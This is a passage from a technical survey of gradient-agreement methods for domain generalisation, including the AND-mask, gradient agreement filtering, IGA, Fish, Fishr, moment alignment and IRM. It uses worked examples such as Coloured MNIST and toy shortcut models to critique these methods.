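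Averaging thus favours shared patterns here, but it can also act like the logical OR to which Parascandolo and colleagues compare it, because a pattern's strength in the average depends on both how many examples support it and how strongly. Chatterjee's two patterns are equally strong in each example, so averaging favours the shared one. In the table with the chess books, each shortcut had five times the gradient of chess in its own book, so averaging favoured the shortcut even though it had half the support.

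Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on MNIST with different shares of shuffled labels. The network eventually fitted all the labels, but it learned the unchanged ones faster. He then limited the influence of extreme gradients by replacing, for each parameter, the c largest and c smallest of the 100 gradients in a batch with the nearest remaining value. If 98 examples have a gradient of 0.01 and two have a gradient of 5, the ordinary sum is 10.98, but with c = 2 it is 1. The AND-mask would keep the full average here, since all 100 signs agree.

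With c above 1, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were still correct, so the network did not memorise many of the wrong ones. However, it underfit the data. With strong clipping, training and test accuracy rose and later fell, partly because a clipped step may not lower the loss. Using a separate gradient for every example also required a lot of computation.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) restates the theory in terms of stability: a direction that many examples support hardly changes when one example is removed. It suggests replacing the average with a median, which would suppress weakly supported directions more strongly. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes experiments that support the theory, using an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. But it cites a later analysis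 in which Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated".

### Filtering small batches

Comparing small batches instead of single examples takes less computation. When several processors train a model in parallel, each computes a gradient on its own small batch before they combine the results. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares these gradients in a method called gradient agreement filtering. The method starts with the gradient of one randomly chosen batch and goes through the others in turn. It adds a gradient to the running sum only if the cosine distance between the two (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) is at most a set threshold. If none of the other gradients qualifies, it skips the step.

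They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with two batches of 100 images, one from each class. With only two batches, the method either averages both gradients or makes no step at all. They gave a share of the training images random wrong labels and tuned the threshold for each case. The validation accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Wrong labels | Averaging | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 63 |
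| 15% | 53 | 60 |
| 30% | 40 | 54 |
| 60% | 20 | 39 |
| 75% | 11 | 13 |

The gain without wrong labels was only 0.2 points before rounding. The best threshold with wrong labels was a cosine distance of 0.97, which allows an angle of up to about 88 degrees. This requires a cosine of at least 0.03, about a hundred times the 0.0003 typical of two random directions in a network with 11 million parameters. When the researchers trained on pure noise, the cosine distance stayed above 0.99 after the first few steps.

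On a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40.2 per cent of the training images, a larger ResNet reached a validation accuracy of 61.4 per cent with filtering and 52.1 per cent without it. Chaubard and colleagues say that the filtered network did not overfit, because its training accuracy was similar, at 59.6 per cent. But if the validation labels are correct, a network that treated training images like new ones would match only about 37 per cent of the training labels (61.4 per cent of the 59.8 per cent that are correct), plus any human mistakes it reproduced. The filtered network therefore probably memorised many training images, although far fewer than the ordinary network, which fitted all of them.

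They also claim large savings in computation because small batches worked best. Each step does take less computation, but on the human-labelled data the filtered network was still improving after 500,000 steps, while the ordinary one had levelled off by 150,000. The result also depends on which batch comes first. If the first batch's gradient is perpendicular to all the others, the method discards the whole step even when the others agree with each other.

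Gradient signs from small batches can be very unreliable. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) measured how often a small batch gives a different sign from the full dataset, giving larger gradients more weight. The rate ranged from 14.5 per cent for a language model on one task to 48.4 per cent for an image model on another. If every parameter had an error rate of 48.4 per cent and batches were independent, two batches would agree on a sign 50.05 per cent of the time. A vote would need many batches to detect such a slight tendency to agree.

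### Agreement in language-model training

Several recent optimisers for large language models use agreement between gradients over time. *Cautious Optimizers* (2024) masks parts of the planned update that conflict with the current gradient. In *AlphaAdam*, Chang, Li and Yuan (2025) build a mask from the consistency between the current gradient and its running average. They report faster convergence than AdamW, a standard optimiser, when training GPT-2 and when adapting RoBERTa and Llama-7B to specific tasks.

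*On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (Joo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its method, Magma, adjusts masked updates according to how well the gradient aligns with its running average. On a one-billion-parameter model, Magma reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by over 19 per cent compared with Adam and over 9 per cent compared with Muon, a newer optimiser.

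However, Joo and colleagues found that masking updates at random can beat recent optimisers, which they attribute to a smoothing effect that depends on the curvature of the loss. A mask can therefore help even if it doesn't depend on gradient agreement. In their CIFAR-10 trials, Parascandolo and colleagues did not test a random mask that blocked the same number of updates, so the trials cannot fully separate the effect of agreement from the effect of masking itself. The different results for true and random labels suggest that agreement mattered, but random labels are also slower to learn under ordinary training.

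None of these gains concerns shortcuts directly. If batches are random samples of the pooled data, a common shortcut gives a consistent signal across batches. *SignMuon* (2026) takes a majority vote among eight processors, but it does so to reduce communication, and a five-to-three vote moves a parameter as far as a unanimous one.

Comparing gradients with a trusted reference avoids relying on the majority. *GradAlign* (2026) uses a small validation set to estimate a target direction and selects the reinforcement-learning examples whose gradients align best with it. But the validation set must be free of the shortcut, and such a set may be as hard to obtain as environment labels.

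### Rare patterns get few votes

A valid pattern that appears in only a few examples may also fail the vote. Suppose one image in a batch of 80 needs a change to a parameter that no other image uses. The other 79 gradients are zero, so the margin is one vote. Even a threshold of 0.05 requires a margin of four, so the mask blocks the change every time the image appears.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this could reduce test accuracy. He calls a label memorised if a model predicts it after training on the example but would be unlikely to do so if that example had been left out. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare, atypical cases, and some of these appear only once in the training set. A model that does not memorise such an example has no other training example to help it predict similar cases in the test set.

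Suppose 1,000 rare types each make up one in 10,000 cases, and the training set has 10,000 examples. About 368 of these types will appear exactly once. Together they account for 3.7 per cent of new cases, so a model that learned nothing from single examples could lose up to 3.7 points of accuracy. Even if a quarter of the labels were wrong, memorising such an example would usually be better than guessing.

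*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) points out that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled examples, which makes it hard to keep only the useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, adds that networks probably memorise all examples from the tail, though only some of them help with at least one test case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples may also help with unfamiliar combinations.

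It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising wrong labels can hurt when there are many of them, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. The CIFAR-10 experiments with wrong labels favour the mask because a wrongly labelled frog contradicts thousands of correctly labelled ones. The relevant test would compare accuracy on common and unusual images, which Parascandolo and colleagues do not report separately.

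In principle, a vote could treat opposing gradients differently from zero gradients. The gradients from the other frog images oppose the one from the mislabeled frog, whereas for a truly novel image the other gradients may all be zero. The AND-mask blocks both updates because it compares the vote margin with the total number of examples. Counting only nonzero gradients would let the novel image's update through, but it would also admit any shortcut that occurs in just one image. Moreover, most parameters in a real network affect many images, so few gradients are exactly zero.

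Lowering the required majority is a simpler remedy. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) does this for the outputs of several teacher models that share a useful behaviour but each have a different unwanted one. Strict agreement can discard the useful behaviour too, so the method requires only a quorum to agree. This helps patterns with broad but incomplete support, though not those with only one source of support.

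*Memorization Sinks* (2025) stores memorised material separately instead of using agreement among examples to filter it out. It divides the neurons in each layer into two groups. Text that recurs in the training data updates only the first group, while all other text updates the second. Researchers can remove the first group after training. But the method sorts text by repetition, so facts and errors that appear only once both update the second group.

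## Penalties on gradient differences: IGA, Fish and Fishr

The AND-mask filters each update but leaves the loss unchanged. Another group of methods adds a term for disagreement to the loss:

L(θ) + λ · (disagreement between the environments' gradients at θ)

Training then searches for parameter settings where the gradients agree, instead of only filtering the steps that lead there. This takes more computation because the gradient of the penalty depends on the Hessian, which describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the whole matrix, but this requires extra passes through the network.

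### Same direction, different lengths

Suppose the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) in environment A and (3, 4) in environment B. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the second is five times as long. The first row of the table shows four measures of agreement for this pair, and the other rows show the same measures for other pairs. The AND-mask has a threshold of 1.

| Gradients from A and B | AND-mask keeps | Cosine similarity | Inner product | Squared distance |
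|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) | both entries | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) | both entries | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 4) and (3, 4) | both entries | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| (3, 4) and (4, −3) | first entry | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | nothing to keep | undefined | 0 | 0 |

By sign and by angle, the first pair agrees perfectly. The inner product is positive, but its size depends mostly on how long the gradients are. The squared distance, which a variance penalty uses, counts the pair as a clear disagreement. The last two measures are closely related:

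‖g_A − g_B‖² = ‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖² − 2 g_A·g_B

In the first row this is 1 + 25 − 10 = 16. A variance penalty therefore rewards a larger inner product and penalises long gradients.

Gradients can differ in length even when the environments share the same mechanism. In the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the cause X1 has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If a model starts by predicting zero, the gradients of the squared error for the weight on X1 are −20 and −40. Gradient descent would increase the weight on this true cause in both environments, but a variance penalty still penalizes the model for the gap of 20.

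### IGA: the variance of the gradients

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, proposed Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA). *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives its plain form:

Σ_e L_e(θ) + λ · trace Var_e(∇L_e(θ))

The trace is the sum of the variances of the gradient's entries across environments. With two environments, it is a quarter of the squared distance between their gradients, so it equals 4 in the first row of the table.

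Koyama and Yamaguchi look for the feature that is most informative about the target among those whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. To test for this, they compare two versions of the model, one after a gradient step on environment e alone and one after a step on the pooled loss. If the relation is the same in every environment, the two versions should make the same predictions. Koyama and Yamaguchi approximate the average KL divergence between these predictions by a multiple of the gradient variance.

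Their own objective differs from the plain form in one respect. It measures the loss after a pooled step of size α:

mean over e of L_e(θ − α∇L(θ)) + λ · trace Var_e(∇L_e(θ))

One of their examples shows why this matters. X1 is noise, Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is eY plus noise, where e differs between environments and every noise term has variance 1. The model predicts θ₁X1 + θ₂X2. The environments' gradients are equal only at θ = (2, 0), where the prediction is 2X1. The mean squared error there is 2, the same as always predicting zero, while the causal rule θ = (1, 0) has an error of 1. A pooled step with α = 0.5 leads from (2, 0) to (1, 0), so the original objective finds the causal rule. The plain form with a very large λ would stay near (2, 0).

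The gradients disagree at the causal rule because its error is the noise in Y, and X2 also contains this noise, in proportion to e. Adding some X2 would therefore lower the loss in each environment, but by a different amount, and the gradient for θ₂ is −2e. So equal gradients do not generally indicate causal prediction. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves that what it calls strongly causal-invariant predictions have equal cross-entropy gradients, but only for a family of environments that meets its assumptions. It claims only that matching gradients "would encourage" such predictions.

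The variance is also zero wherever all the gradients are zero. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, point out that IGA is therefore identical to ERM if the ERM solution is optimal in every training environment. A model that follows the arrows or the notes in the two chess books is such a solution.

Koyama and Yamaguchi's results on the linear version of the spirals fit this objection. With five shortcut inputs and five environments, one linear rule can fit every shortcut. IGA's test error was 36 per cent, close to ERM's 37, while the AND-mask's was 1 per cent. With ten environments, such a rule generally no longer exists, and IGA's error fell to 3 per cent, against 6 for ERM.

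Koyama and Yamaguchi show that their objective approximately bounds the loss in any environment whose distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions. These weights must add up to 1 but can be negative, and increasing the penalty weight λ covers weights further below zero. In Coloured MNIST, the test environment has weights of 8 and −7, because colour matches the label there in 8 · 0.8 − 7 · 0.9 = 0.1 of cases. This is far outside the ordinary mixtures of the two training environments, and test accuracy levelled off only at a λ of around 10,000.

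The main practical obstacle is that small batches add noise, which inflates the variance just as it inflates the IRMv1 penalty. Koyama and Yamaguchi could train good models only by using all the data at every step, so they could not apply IGA to datasets as large as CIFAR-10.

### Fish: the inner product

Shi and colleagues reward the inner product instead:

L(θ) − γ · (average of g_i · g_j over all pairs of environments)

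A large inner product means that learning from one environment also helps in the other, as with the stiffness that Fort and colleagues measured. A similar earlier method, meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG), splits the environments into two groups and, according to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, essentially maximises the inner product between the groups' gradients.

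Optimising this reward directly is expensive, because the derivative of g_A · g_B is H_B g_A + H_A g_B, where H_A and H_B are the two environments' Hessians. Shi and colleagues avoid second derivatives with an algorithm called Fish. It copies the model and lets the copy take one ordinary gradient step per environment, in random order. The original model then moves part of the way towards the copy:

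θ_new = θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

where θ̃ is the final position of the copy and ε is a number that sets how far the model moves.

To see how this rewards the inner product, take two environments and a step size α. If A comes first, the copy moves to θ − αg_A. The gradient of B at this new point is approximately

g_B − αH_B g_A

because the Hessian describes how the gradient changes after a small move. The copy's total displacement is therefore

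θ̃ − θ ≈ −α(g_A + g_B) + α²H_B g_A

If B comes first, the last term is α²H_A g_B instead. Averaging over the two orders gives

−α(g_A + g_B) + (α²/2) · ∇(g_A · g_B)

This is a descent step on α(L_A + L_B) − (α²/2) g_A · g_B. One line of the published proof gives the last term the wrong sign, but the lines around it are correct. Fish therefore needs only ordinary gradients and a second copy of the parameters. In one experiment it was about ten times faster than direct optimisation.

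The theorem that justifies Fish states that, as α approaches zero, the part of its update that differs from ERM points in the direction that increases the inner product. But this part has size α², so it becomes negligible relative to the ERM part, which has size α. Dividing the update by 2α shows that, with two environments, the inner-product reward has weight γ = α/4, which is only 0.025 for α = 0.1. Shi and colleagues also derived a version that sets this weight separately, but changing the weight made little difference in their experiments.

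A small weight γ also keeps the reward, which grows with gradient length, from outweighing the loss. Suppose the losses are θ²/2 in A and 3θ²/2 in B, both minimized at zero. The mean loss is θ² and the inner product of the gradients is 3θ², so the full objective is (1 − 3γ)θ². If γ exceeds 1/3, the objective falls without limit as θ moves away from the shared minimum. Starting from θ = 1 with α = 0.1, Fish's copy of the parameter reaches 0.63 after one step on each loss, whereas a single step along the sum of the two original gradients would reach 0.60. The reward makes the move slightly smaller because the gradients are longer further from the minimum.

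Near a shared minimum, the inner-product reward works against the aim of Parascandolo and colleagues, because it slows training most along directions in which both losses curve steeply. With γ = 0.5 and a mean curvature of 0.525, it cuts the speed by about half if both environments have curvature 0.525, but by only a tenth if their curvatures are 0.05 and 1. The geometric mean instead slows training only in the second case. Any benefit of the inner product must therefore come from other parts of the landscape. When they optimised their objective directly, Shi and colleagues divided the inner product by the gradients' lengths, which gives the cosine and removes the dependence on length.

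The clearest evidence for Fish comes from pictures of squares and ovals in which each environment has its own two colours, one for each shape. A network can classify every training picture by memorising the colours, but the test pictures are coloured at random. With ten environments, Fish reached 100 per cent test accuracy while ERM stayed at chance. ERM needed 40 or more environments to reach 95 per cent, much as ordinary training eventually learned the spirals.

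Fish's performance with ten environments also fell to chance when the researchers formed the batches at random instead of by environment, and when all of a copy's steps used data from a single environment. Fish therefore needed batches from different environments on this task, although random grouping made much less difference on photographs.

### Fishr: the spread of individual gradients

IGA and Fish use one average gradient per environment, which hides differences between examples. If environment A has two examples with gradients −1 and 1, and B has two with gradients −10 and 10, both averages are zero. *Fishr* compares the spread instead. For each environment it computes v_e, a list with the variance of the individual examples' gradients for each parameter. With v̄ for the average of these lists, the penalty is

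(1/d) · Σ_e ‖v_e − v̄‖²

so it is low when the examples in different environments pull on each parameter with a similar spread of force.

This spread is also related to the Hessian. Consider a classifier with one input x and one weight w that predicts label 1 with probability p = σ(wx). For an example with label y (0 or 1), the gradient is (p − y)x and the second derivative is p(1 − p)x². If p is the true probability of label 1, the average of (p − y)² is p(1 − p), so the average squared gradient equals the average second derivative. At a minimum, the mean gradient is zero, so the average squared gradient is also the gradient variance. Matching gradient variances then matches the diagonal of the Hessian without computing second derivatives.

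The match depends on the predicted probabilities being right. Suppose a model for Coloured MNIST uses colour, coded as x = ±1, to predict the label with 85 per cent confidence. Its curvature is 0.85 · 0.15 = 0.1275 in both training environments, but the gradient variance is 0.16 in one and 0.09 in the other. Fishr therefore penalises the model even though the Hessians are equal. Changing w does not alter either variance in this simple model, so the penalty could fall only if the network changed the colour feature itself.

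The Fishr penalty can also be zero when the environments are inconsistent. In the two-bowl example, both environments have zero loss at the shared minimum, so every example has a zero gradient there. The gradient variances and the Fishr penalty are therefore zero, although the Hessians differ and the inconsistency score is 20ε. Like IGA, Fishr does not penalize a patchwork solution that fits every example perfectly.

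Fishr also encourages similar losses across environments. For the constant a classifier adds to its output, each example's gradient is p − y, whose square is the squared error, so matching the variances for this parameter roughly matches the mean squared errors. *Fishr* presents this as an advantage, but it gives the penalty the same weakness as the inconsistency score when one environment is noisier. In the three-variable example with squared error, the individual gradients for the weight on X1 have variances of 400 and 1,600 under the causal rule, so Fishr would heavily penalize the correct solution.

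Computing a separate gradient for every example across a whole network would take too much memory, so Fishr usually does it only for the final layer. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared Fishr with ERM on a five-class photograph dataset. A training step took 0.40 seconds with ERM and used 6.9 gigabytes of memory, while Fishr took 0.75 seconds and used 14.1 gigabytes.

### Choosing the update, or searching for agreement

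Newer methods try to get the benefits of agreement without differentiating a penalty. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that Fish's direction fluctuates because it visits the environments one after another. On Coloured MNIST and a collection of photographs and drawings, they found that the angles between Fish's update and the environments' gradients varied considerably, with no significant improvement over ERM. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, had found on their coloured shapes that the normalised inner product rose under Fish and stayed level under ERM.

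In Pareto optimal gradient matching, each environment trains its own copy of the model for a while, which gives one displacement h_e per environment. The method then looks for an update close to their average h̄ that does as much as possible for the environment it helps least. To find it, the method chooses weights that add up to 1, combines the displacements into a weighted average h_π, and uses

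h = h̄ + κ‖h̄‖ · h_π/‖h_π‖

The number κ limits how far the update may depart from the average, and κ = 0 gives the average itself. The method treats the displacements as fixed data, so it needs no second derivatives. Do and colleagues also stress that its computation grows in proportion to the number of environments instead of the number of pairs. Fish also avoids comparing pairs explicitly, and Shi and colleagues had already noted that the sum of all pairwise inner products can be computed in linear time from ‖Σg_e‖² − Σ‖g_e‖².

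An update can also help every environment without using only what they share. In the chess book example, the two displacements are (1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0.2) for arrows, notes and chess. The books are symmetric, so the best weights are equal and h_π is the average. The update is (1 + κ) · (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), a longer version of the ordinary average. It helps both books, but each shortcut still grows two and a half times as fast as chess.

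*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) adapts ideas from simulated annealing, a search method based on random moves. Early in training, the method repeatedly perturbs the parameters in search of a point where the environments' gradients align. Searching early makes sense if networks come to rely on shortcuts early, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof suggests for one case. The search needs only ordinary gradients to evaluate a candidate point, and it can be combined with other training methods.

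SAGE, the method of Ballas and Diou, turns this into a continuous rule. It computes S, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of environments, and adds random noise of size γ(1 − S) to each gradient. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 5, S is 1 and there is no noise, while perpendicular gradients give noise of size γ. In a small demonstration on a loss with two minima, ordinary training, a sharpness-based method and training with constant noise all ended in the same minimum, while training with noise scaled by disagreement escaped to the other.

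However, cosines become unreliable near a minimum that all environments share. The true gradients vanish there, so each batch's gradient is mostly sampling error. In a large network, such gradients are nearly perpendicular to each other, so SAGE would add noise at almost full strength where training should settle.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) object to alignment itself in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*. They argue that shortcuts often determine the dominant gradient direction, so aligning gradients with it can reinforce the shortcuts. Their optimiser, GENIE, rescales the updates so that no small group of parameters dominates the one-step generalization ratio, which is the expected fall in test loss divided by the fall in training loss after one step. They only conjecture that spreading this ratio evenly across parameters improves generalisation.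 GENIE doesn't use environment labels either, so a shortcut that helps in every batch would look as reliable as the mechanism.

### Moment alignment

Chen and colleagues treat IRM, gradient matching and Hessian matching as one family. Their theory starts from the transfer measure, the largest amount by which a model's excess loss in a new environment can exceed its excess loss in the training environments. Excess loss is loss above the lowest achievable value. The measure covers only the set Γ of models whose loss in every training environment is at most δ_S above that of a reference solution θ*.

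Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The new environment is a mixture of the training environments, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
- Each loss is ν-strongly convex in the parameters of the final layer, which means that its curvature is at least ν in every direction.
- The losses have enough derivatives for the expansion below.
- One classifier, θ*, is optimal in all training environments at once.

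With δ = 2δ_S/ν, the transfer measure is then at most

max over i ≠ j of Σ_{n=2}^{N} (1/n!) · δ^{n/2} · ‖∇ⁿL_j(θ*) − ∇ⁿL_i(θ*)‖ + o(δ^{N/2})

where ∇ⁿL is the collection of all nth derivatives and o(δ^{N/2}) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with δ^{N/2} as δ shrinks. (The printed theorem also raises the norm to the power n, which conflicts with its own corollary for N = 2.) For N = 2, the sum has one term, ½δ‖H_j − H_i‖.

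The proof starts from strong convexity, which means that moving a distance r from θ* raises each loss by at least ½νr². A model in Γ can raise it by at most δ_S, so r² is at most 2δ_S/ν, which is δ. Within this distance, a Taylor expansion around θ* describes how the losses of two environments differ. The first-order term is zero because both gradients are zero at θ*, and the next term depends on the difference between the Hessians.

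A second theorem drops the assumption of a shared optimum. It chooses θ* from a set of compromise solutions for which the same limit on r still holds, and picks the one whose largest environment gradient is as small as possible. For N = 2, the bound becomes

½ · max over i ≠ j of [ (gap_j − gap_i) + √δ‖∇L_j − ∇L_i‖ + ½δ‖H_j − H_i‖ ] + o(δ)

where gap_i is the difference between environment i's loss at θ* and the lowest loss it could reach on its own. The methods now correspond to different parts of the bound:

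| Method | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| IRMv1 | the size of each environment's gradient, and so the differences between them |
| IGA, Fish, AND-mask | differences between gradients |
| Fishr, CORAL | differences between Hessians |
| Closed-Form Moment Alignment | both kinds of difference |

CORAL matches the covariance of the network's features across environments. It belongs with Fishr because the Hessian of a linear final layer contains products of pairs of features. Chen and colleagues derive Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA) from the theory. It adds one penalty on differences between gradients and another on differences between Hessians, and calculates both from explicit formulas for the final layer. The number of entries in the Hessian grows with the square of the number of classes, so the fast version needed about 75 gigabytes for 65 classes, while a slower version needed less than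 14.

In one experiment on photographs of faces, the Hessian penalty dropped sharply when CMA's penalties took effect, and accuracy on the worst group rose at about the same time. Chen and colleagues take this as support for matching Hessians, but the gradient penalty started at the same step, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The main theorem is weaker than it looks. Every model in Γ has an excess loss of at most δ_S in each training environment. The new environment is a mixture of the training environments, so its loss is a weighted average of theirs, and the excess loss there is also at most δ_S, whether or not the Hessians match. The N = 2 bound equals (δ_S/ν)‖H_j − H_i‖, so it improves on this simple argument only when the Hessians differ by less than ν, the smallest curvature the theorem allows. In the two-bowl example, the smallest curvature is 0.05 and the Hessians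 differ by about 1.34, so the theorem's bound is about 27δ_S, although the transfer measure cannot exceed δ_S.

Chen and colleagues defend the mixture assumption by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that requires many suitable components, and a training set contains only the few environments that were collected. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may fail or be impossible to check in practice. It fails for Coloured MNIST, whose test environment has weights of 8 and −7.

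## Counterexamples: agreement on the wrong feature

In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, so colour is a useful shortcut in both. A model with a single weight is enough to show what each method does with such a shortcut.

### A single weight on colour

Let x be +1 for red and −1 for green, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model output wx. It then predicts with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) that the label matches the colour. If the two match in a share q of an environment's examples, the gradient of the average logistic loss is

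dL/dw = σ(w) − q

because each matching example contributes σ(w) − 1 and each of the others contributes σ(w).

At w = 0 the gradients are −0.4 and −0.3, so both environments raise the weight. The 80 per cent environment reaches its optimum at ln 4, or 1.386, and its gradient is positive beyond that point. An AND-mask that requires unanimity stops there if it takes small steps without momentum. ERM continues to ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.735. In the test environment, where colour matches the label only 10 per cent of the time, the results are:

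| | Weight | Confidence in colour | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of colour | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% (guessing) |
| AND-mask | 1.386 | 80% | 1.47 | 10% |
| ERM | 1.735 | 85% | 1.72 | 10% |

The mask makes the model less confident but does not change any of its decisions. The final weight also depends on where training starts. When the weight is between 1.386 and 2.197, the two gradients have opposite signs, so the mask stops it from changing. A weight that starts above this range falls only to 2.197, the optimum of the 90 per cent environment, and ends up larger than under ERM.

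The two gradients differ by 0.1 at every value of w, so IGA's variance penalty is a constant here and cannot influence the weight. (It does have an effect if the network computes w as a product of two factors, because the gradient for each factor then depends on the other.) Fish's reward does vary with w, but it leaves the optimum unchanged. With reward weight γ, the derivative of the full objective is

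(σ(w) − 0.85) · (1 − 2γ · σ(w)(1 − σ(w)))

and for any γ below 2 this is zero only at the ERM solution.

The IRMv1 penalty, summed over both environments, is w² · [(σ(w) − 0.9)² + (σ(w) − 0.8)²]. It is zero only at w = 0, but it is just 0.015 at the ERM solution, so a weight near zero gives a lower objective than one near the ERM solution only if the penalty weight λ exceeds about 37. Even then, training may not reach a weight near zero, because the penalty rises to 0.036 near w = 0.8 and falls again to a local minimum of 0.014 near w = 1.65. A model that learns to use colour before the full penalty applies can therefore get stuck near this local minimum, however large λ becomes.

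IRMv1 can end in a solution like w = 0, where the model has learned nothing, even when the data contain a useful invariant feature. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two ways of optimising IRMv1 on three classification tasks. With one of them, the training and test losses were 0.69 on every task, which is about ln 2, the loss of a model that always gives both labels equal probability. On the same tasks, the test losses were 0.47, 0.58 and 0.24 for a reference model called the oracle, and 1.16, 1.44 and 0.73 for ERM. The apparently uninformative model beat ERM on all three tasks, so a lower test loss than ERM's is weak evidence that a method has found the mechanism.

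If colour matched the label 85 per cent of the time in both environments, their gradients would be identical at every weight and the IRMv1 penalty would be zero at the ERM solution. In the training data, colour would look like an invariant predictor. No comparison of the two environments, whether of their optima or of the sign, angle or size of their gradients, could show that colour was spurious.

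### When a learned shortcut does harm

When the model includes the digit as well as colour, ordinary training can rely on either. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a linear logistic classifier with two binary inputs, one invariant and one a shortcut, and a small penalty on the squared weights. If the shortcut matches the label more often than the invariant input does, on average over the training environments, the classifier's decisions follow the shortcut alone. In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 85 per cent of the time on average and the digit 75 per cent, so the classifier follows colour.

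The proof compares each pair of weights with the same pair swapped. Swapping leaves the penalty on the weights the same and changes the loss only on examples where the two inputs disagree. If the shortcut is right in most of these, giving it the larger weight lowers the loss.

Whether this choice does harm depends on the new environment. The shortcut rule's extra error there is the percentage of examples in which the invariant input matches the label, minus the percentage in which the shortcut does. In the Coloured MNIST test, the difference is 75 − 10 = 65 percentage points. If colour still matched the label 80 per cent of the time, the shortcut rule would be five points more accurate than the digit rule.

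Li also shows that if the invariant input is always right, the classifier still gives the shortcut some weight, but less than it gives the invariant input. The classifier then makes no mistakes in any environment, although a reversed shortcut makes it less confident. Evidence that a model has learned a shortcut is therefore not enough to predict that it will fail.

### Counting environments against features

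Real data can contain many shortcuts, and a model can combine them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski calculate how many environments IRM needs in order to rule out such combinations. In their model, nature first draws a label y of +1 or −1, then two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(y · μ_c, σ_c² I)

z_e ~ N(y · μ_e, σ_e² I)

The d_c invariant features in z_c have the same distribution in every environment, given the label. The d_e environment-dependent features in z_e have a different mean μ_e, and possibly a different variance, in each environment. The learner receives unlimited data from each of E environments, with each input given by x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information.

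If f is linear, the threshold is d_e environments. With more than d_e, and barring special coincidences among the means and variances, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier does not use z_e. With d_e or fewer, and linearly independent means, some representation that uses z_e satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so the shortcut scores better on IRM's own objective.

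A small example shows how a shortcut passes the test. Suppose there are two environment-dependent features and two environments, with equally common labels:

| | Means of the two features | Variance of each | Mean of their sum | Variance of the sum | Best weight on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | y and 0 | 1 | y | 2 | 1 |
| Environment 2 | 0 and 2y | 2 | 2y | 4 | 1 |

For a Gaussian feature with mean m·y and variance v, the best logistic weight is 2m/v, which is 1 for the sum in both rows. IRM therefore accepts the sum, although only one of its two parts predicts the label in each environment. A classifier that uses only the sum is right 76 per cent of the time in the first environment and 84 per cent in the second. Reversing the means in a new environment lowers these rates to 24 and 16 per cent. IRM would reject the sum if a third training environment had means y and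 y and variance 1, because the best weight on the sum there is 2.

The general proof requires a direction p for which p · μ_e is the same multiple of σ_e² in every environment. This gives one equation per environment and one unknown per feature, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than features. With more environments, at least one mean is a linear combination of the others, and the equations are generally inconsistent unless the representation drops z_e.

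At the start of training, an AND-mask that requires unanimity would block both features in the example, because each has a zero gradient in one environment. But if the means were (2y, y) and (y, 2y), with variance 1 in both environments, all four gradients would have the same sign. The mask would then let both features through, and IRM would also accept their sum.

The spirals dataset of Parascandolo and colleagues has 32 environments and 32 shortcut inputs, which puts it exactly at this limit, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the shortcuts have no noise.

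Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six environment-dependent features. The invariant features allowed 71.9 per cent accuracy, while the others allowed 99.8 per cent on new data from similar environments. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when the correlations reversed. With exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution, and with more than six it did far better. The earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues would require more than nine environments here. Even above the threshold, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

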